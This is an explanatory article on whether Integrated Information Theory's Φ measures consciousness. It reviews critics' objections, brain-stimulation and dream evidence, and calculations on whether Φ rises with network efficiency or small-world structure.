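- **The states.** A line could simply be live or dead, or it could have hundreds of voltage levels.

In IIT the right choices are those that maximise integrated information, so finding them requires searching all the possibilities. The theory also assumes a smallest unit and a smallest time step. Barrett and colleagues point out that successful theories in fundamental physics use continuous fields instead, and think IIT would need a new formulation to fit them.

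The western American power grid that Watts and Strogatz studied has fewer than three links per node, far from a dense lattice. By Tononi and Boly's standard, it should break into many small complexes. If so, the grid as a whole isn't conscious and the critics chose a poor example. This is a rough guess, because it treats every power line as a simple link and ignores the electronics that control the flow.

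The critics have a stronger case with tiny systems, where the calculation is feasible. IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, classes a photodiode circuit as minimally conscious. The circuit has a light detector and one other element, and each affects the other, much like A and B above. Merker and colleagues used this case in their response. IIT's developers thus attribute some consciousness to a trivial device, so they can't reject the power-grid example merely because a conscious machine sounds absurd. They have to show that the grid's integrated information is too low.

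### Brain stimulation and recalled dreams

The best-known evidence for IIT comes from stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording the electrical response at the scalp. In conscious people the response spreads widely over the cortex and differs from one electrode to the next. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in some patients with brain injuries, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how varied the response is. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in quiet wakefulness, and clinicians have used it to assess patients who can't respond.

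*Measures of differentiation and integration*, a commentary by Massimini, Sarasso and colleagues (2022), defended such measures as a step closer to consciousness. The results show that something like differentiation combined with integration accompanies consciousness in people. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have developed PCI without some version of IIT.

But PCI is only a proxy for Φ, not an approximation, because there is no reason to think its value is close to that of Φ. It measures how varied the effects are that spread across the cortex in response to a stimulus, without comparing the whole brain with its parts or looking for the complex with the highest φs. Merker and colleagues think Φ measures something close to this, so they can accept every PCI result and still deny that Φ is consciousness.

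Barrett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating two forms of the theory. Strong IIT identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every physical system. Under weak IIT, researchers look only for brain measures that help explain consciousness in particular experiments. The PCI results support the weak form as much as the strong one. They arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory, in which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes. The critics' argument about power grids applies to strong IIT, and weak IIT could still hold even if that argument is correct.

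Dreams look like better evidence, because a dreaming person doesn't respond to the outside world. A measure that is low in dreamless sleep and high in dreaming therefore can't simply be tracking responsiveness. Tononi and Boly say that IIT explains the return of consciousness in dreaming sleep.

Researchers learn about a dream only if the sleeper wakes up and remembers it. If the cortex's organisation serves memory, as Merker and colleagues propose, a brain in a high-complexity state may be better at remembering dreams, while a person in deep sleep might have experiences and forget them at once. People would report more dreams after high-complexity sleep whether complexity tracked experience or memory, so the correlation between complexity and dream reports can't show which of the two it measures.

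Waking people and asking them immediately leaves less time to forget, but even a report made seconds later relies on memory. This also weakens the critics' explanation, because experiences that leave no memory or other trace are very hard to test for. The simpler reading is that people who report nothing after deep sleep often experienced nothing.

### What else could Φ measure?

In another of the commentaries, the philosopher Niccolò Negro made the objection more precise by asking why consciousness should be the only interpretation of Φ. Answering this question doesn't require deciding whether power grids are conscious. A formula alone doesn't determine what it measures, so Tononi needs a reason for choosing consciousness over the alternatives.

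Φ might measure efficient causal change or agency instead of consciousness. Desmond and Huneman propose that measures of integrated information are easier to interpret as measures of agency. They agree with the critics that treating consciousness as efficient network activity broadens the concept so much that it loses meaning. They still expect their interpretation to be useful to consciousness research, because agency and consciousness correspond in many, though not all, respects.

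Tononi's main reason for saying that Φ measures consciousness is that he derived the postulates from properties of experience. The derivation supports a weaker conclusion than the theory needs. If every experience is one whole, it may be reasonable to expect that whatever supports an experience is causally one whole, but it doesn't follow that every causally unified thing has an experience. The five postulates together rule out many more systems than integration alone does, but the photodiode circuit still satisfies them, and it can't report whether it experiences anything.

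Besides deriving the identity, Tononi and Boly call it "explanatory", meaning that the causal structure of a complex should account for how an experience feels, down to its details. Their best-developed case is the experience of space. In a flat grid of units, each connected to its neighbours, a group of adjoining units can't be divided without cutting a connection, so every such group contributes to the causal structure. A group with a gap in it contributes nothing as a whole. The groups without gaps overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in the visual field. A chain of units with connections running one way gives a structure with a direction, which Tononi's colleagues have matched to the feeling that time flows.

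Barrett and colleagues consider this account a notable achievement and say no other major theory accounts for these features. They add that it doesn't require calculating Φ, because in such simple systems the wiring alone shows which groups contribute. It is therefore evidence for a link between causal structure and the quality of experience, but it gives little support to Φ as a measure of the amount of consciousness.

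Matching the structure of spatial experience doesn't single out IIT either. Rudrauf and Williford have a rival model of consciousness based on projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective, in which experience is organised around a point of view. They and their colleagues have used it to explain why the moon looks larger near the horizon. To choose between the two accounts, researchers would need a feature of spatial experience that they predict differently.

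## Do calculations show that Φ rises with small-world structure?

Calculations so far don't show that Φ rises with small-world structure. In the largest test, a proxy for Φ rose as a network's paths became shorter, but it didn't depend on the clustering that small-world structure also requires. Other proxies rank networks differently, and nobody appears to have calculated Φ itself for a small-world network of useful size.

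The claim that Φ measures efficiency can mean three things:

- Φ rises with global efficiency, so networks with shorter paths have a higher Φ.
- Φ rises with small-world structure, which requires high clustering as well as short paths.
- Φ rises with causal economy, so among networks that do the same job, those with fewer elements have a higher Φ.

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf use "efficient" to mean causal economy, as the first footnote of their 2022 response explains. The footnote cites the paper that introduced IIT 3.0, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), for systems that do the same thing although only one has a positive Φ. One way to build such a pair is to imitate a network that has feedback with a feed-forward network that has a separate copy of every unit for each time step. Imitating three units for ten steps then takes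 about thirty units. The larger network has no feedback, so its Φ is zero.

Causal economy alone doesn't produce a high Φ, though. A circuit that adds two numbers in a single pass has a Φ of zero even if it uses as few gates as possible. Causal economy also has no fixed relation to path length or clustering, so the critics could be right about it even if Φ were unrelated to small-world structure.

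### A test on 100-node networks

Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, tested the relation to global efficiency on Watts–Strogatz networks. Their proxy was geometric integrated information, Φᴳ, which researchers can estimate from recorded activity. One statistical model predicts the network's present activity from its activity a moment earlier. A second model does the same, but allows no influence between two parts of the network. If the activity follows a normal distribution,

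Φᴳ = ½ log₂(|Σ′|/|Σ|),

where |Σ| and |Σ′| are the determinants of the covariance matrices of the two models' errors. Φᴳ is zero if separating the parts makes the predictions no worse.

Like Φ, this measure requires a search for the weakest division. There are 524,287 ways to split 20 nodes into two groups, and more than 536 million to split 30. Toker and Sommer shortened the search by calculating the correlation between each pair of nodes and treating correlations stronger than a cut-off as links. They then applied spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting a network into two well-separated groups of similar size. They repeated this with many cut-offs and kept the split with the lowest Φᴳ after adjusting for group size.

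The shortcut found the best split in 95 of 100 simulated networks with 14 or 16 nodes. In recordings from the cortex of two macaques, it did so for 113 of 224 sets of 14 electrodes, but its average error was at most 0.0002 bits.

The main test used 50 networks at each of 19 values of the rewiring probability p, from 0.001 to 1. Each had 100 nodes and an average of six links per node. The nodes were noisy oscillators, and every link had the same strength. Φᴳ rose with p and levelled off around p = 0.4, as global efficiency did. Across all the networks, Φᴳ had a correlation of 0.91 with global efficiency and −0.90 with modularity, which measures how clearly a network divides into groups.

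Toker and Sommer concluded that efficiency supports integration and that modular structure keeps information separate. Their test can't isolate either effect, because rewiring raises efficiency while lowering both modularity and clustering.

### Modular networks and clustered networks

Modularity, which is easy to confuse with clustering, is the share of links that fall within groups, minus the share expected by chance. Clustering depends on triangles. A network in which every node links to every other has a clustering coefficient C of 1 but a modularity of zero, because it has no separate groups. Two large groups joined by one link have a modularity of about 0.5, even if neither group contains a triangle. Toker and Sommer's result for modularity therefore doesn't show that clustering reduces integration, and they report no result for clustering.

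Their curve gives indirect evidence about clustering. By p = 0.4, only about a fifth of the lattice's clustering is left, since (1−0.4)³ is 0.22. Clustering keeps falling as p rises further, but Φᴳ stays level. If clustering contributed much to Φᴳ, then Φᴳ should peak at the lower values of p where small worlds lie and fall towards the random graph. So for this proxy, the evidence favours global efficiency over small-world structure.

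### Eight nodes and six measures

In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2019) compared six proxies on eight-node networks and got a very different ordering. The table shows how four of their six networks rank on two of the proxies. Decoder-based Φ measures how much harder it is to work out a network's past state from its present one after the network is split. The efficiency values follow from the networks' shapes.

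| Network | Global efficiency | Rank by Φᴳ | Rank by decoder-based Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-way ring | 0.56 | 3 | 5 |
| Two-way ring with two long-range links | above 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| Every node linked to every other | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The least efficient of these networks ranked first and the most efficient ranked last. The proxies also differed on shortcuts, with four of the six ranking the plain two-way ring above the ring with long-range links and the other two ranking it below.

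Part of the conflict with Toker and Sommer probably comes from the strength of the links. Mediano and colleagues rescaled every network to a spectral radius of 0.9, which made each link in the fully connected network only a seventh as strong as a link in the one-way ring. Toker and Sommer kept the number and strength of links fixed. The ranking also depends on the spectral radius. At 0.5, the one-way ring loses first place on one of the proxies to two networks that earlier researchers had optimised for that proxy.

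Mediano and colleagues also ranked the networks by a small-world index, which compares clustering with path length. They report a correlation of about −0.4 between this ranking and the rankings by several proxies, and conclude that more complex networks integrate less information. But the rankings they print give a correlation of −0.2 for Φᴳ and almost zero for decoder-based Φ. With only six networks, even −0.4 could easily be due to chance.

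Their more important finding is that measures built on the same idea can rank the same networks differently, so a result for Φᴳ may not hold for Φ. They also point out that their proxies depend on the states a network tends to visit, whereas Φ accounts for every possible state.

### How well proxies match Φ

Researchers can check a proxy for Φ only on networks small enough to calculate Φ itself. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, calculated Φ under IIT 3.0 for 2,032 random networks of three to six on-off nodes. They compared the highest Φ across each network's states with several proxies.

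| Proxy | Rank correlation with Φ | Without networks where Φ is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Decoder-based Φ | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| How hard the activity is to compress | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The last column matters because a Φ of 0 or 1 usually meant a network without effective feedback or a simple loop. Each proxy succeeded partly by distinguishing these two simple cases. PCI, the brain-stimulation index, also relies on compression, so the same caution applies to it.

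A low score on these proxies was a good sign of a low Φ, but networks with high scores had widely varying values of Φ. Nilsen and colleagues didn't test Φᴳ. If Φᴳ behaves like the proxies they tested, Toker and Sommer's result is better evidence that inefficient networks have a low Φ than that efficient ones have a high Φ. These results also don't show that a correlation found in networks of six nodes holds in networks of a hundred.

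An earlier link between Φ and small-world structure depended on which version of Φ was used. *A new measure based on degree distribution that links information theory* (Hadley, McGranaghan and colleagues, 2012) introduced a score for how much the nodes of a network differ in their connections. Networks with high scores tended to have clusters and short paths. In random networks of 11 nodes, the score correlated at 0.91 with the 2003 version of Φ. But the score is highest when each node links to half of the others, so the highest-scoring networks are far from sparse. The 2003 calculation also contained a mathematical error, and a later version of Φ didn't correlate well with the score.

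### Aaronson's expander graphs

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to IIT on his blog using expander graphs, which have short paths but need no clustering. An expander graph is a sparse network without bottlenecks. Any group of up to half the nodes has links to the rest in proportion to its size. Aaronson argued that simple logic gates wired in this way could have a larger Φ than a human brain even if they only checked a code for errors. A large enough plain square grid of gates could also have a very large Φ. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

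If Aaronson's calculation is right, small-world structure isn't necessary for a large Φ. Expanders have short paths but often very few triangles. A large square grid has long paths and no triangles.

Comparing small worlds with expanders also shows that a network can have short paths and still be easy to divide. On the 1,000-node ring with ten links per node, cutting the ring in half severs 30 of the 5,000 links. Moving 78 links at random makes the ring a small world, but cutting it in half still severs only about 70. Any even split of a random graph of this size severs about 1,000 links or more. Φ is not a count of severed links, but if it depends on a network's weakest division, a small world's Φ may be much closer to the original ring's than its path length suggests.

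IIT's supporters reply that Φ belongs to physical units with particular states and rules, whereas a graph is an abstraction and specifies neither. This is a good reason not to treat Φ as a property of graphs, but it is a weaker answer to Aaronson, because he specified what the gates do and someone could build his circuit. The theory would still have to establish which physical units in that circuit have the highest integrated information.

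### The same wiring with different rules

An exact formula from Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, shows how much the units' rules matter. In a one-way ring of n on-off units, each unit copies the one before it with probability η and otherwise takes the opposite state. When all the units are in the same state, the 2026 revision of IIT 4.0 gives

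φs = min{2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η}.

The first term is the loss from the weakest cut, which removes two links. The second term measures how uncertain the next state is, and the revision uses it as an upper limit.

Two rings of three units can have identical wiring, and so identical path lengths and clustering, but different φs. A ring whose units copy one another with 75% reliability has a φs of 0.49, while one whose units copy perfectly has a φs of zero, because its next state is certain. φs peaks at about 0.82, when reliability is about 83%. The same formula also gives zero for the pair of units that copy each other perfectly, which served earlier as an example of integration.

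Φ depends on the kind of rule the nodes follow as well as the rule's reliability. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) reports an average Φ of 3.0, under IIT 3.0, for a three-node network of XOR gates, which switch on when their inputs differ. For AND gates, which switch on only when all their inputs are on, the average is 0.277. Changing one of two inputs always changes an XOR gate's output, but it changes an AND gate's output only when the other input is on.

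Tanabe's formula also gives a direct comparison with global efficiency. The table uses the reliability that gives each ring its highest φs.

| Units in the ring | Global efficiency | Highest φs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Here φs rises as efficiency falls, but at a fixed reliability of 75% it drops from 0.66 for two units to 0.49 for three. The rings also differ in size, so the table doesn't show how rewiring would affect a network with a fixed number of units. It does rule out a general law that more efficient networks have more integrated information.

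### Lattices in IIT 4.0

The other calculations with IIT 4.0 seem to give lattices a higher Φ than networks with random shortcuts. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, found that a modular network split into three complexes, while a small lattice of specialised units had a high Φ. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) suggests a possible reason, which is that the relations among a system's causes and effects contribute most to Φ when these follow a regular pattern. A uniform grid might produce such a pattern, but random wiring can't.

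Calculated values also depend on the version of the theory. Albantakis and colleagues calculated a φs of 1.74 for a one-way ring of six units. The first term in Tanabe's formula equals 1.74 when the units are about 98% reliable, but the limit added in 2026 would then reduce φs to about 0.16.

Testing the small-world claim properly would require calculating φs and Φ while changing p and keeping the units' rules fixed. No published study appears to have done this with IIT 4.0. Calculating φs alone requires searching every way of cutting the system, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports 150 cuts for four units and 1,061 for five. A network would need far more than five units to be sparse and highly clustered and still have much shorter paths than a lattice.
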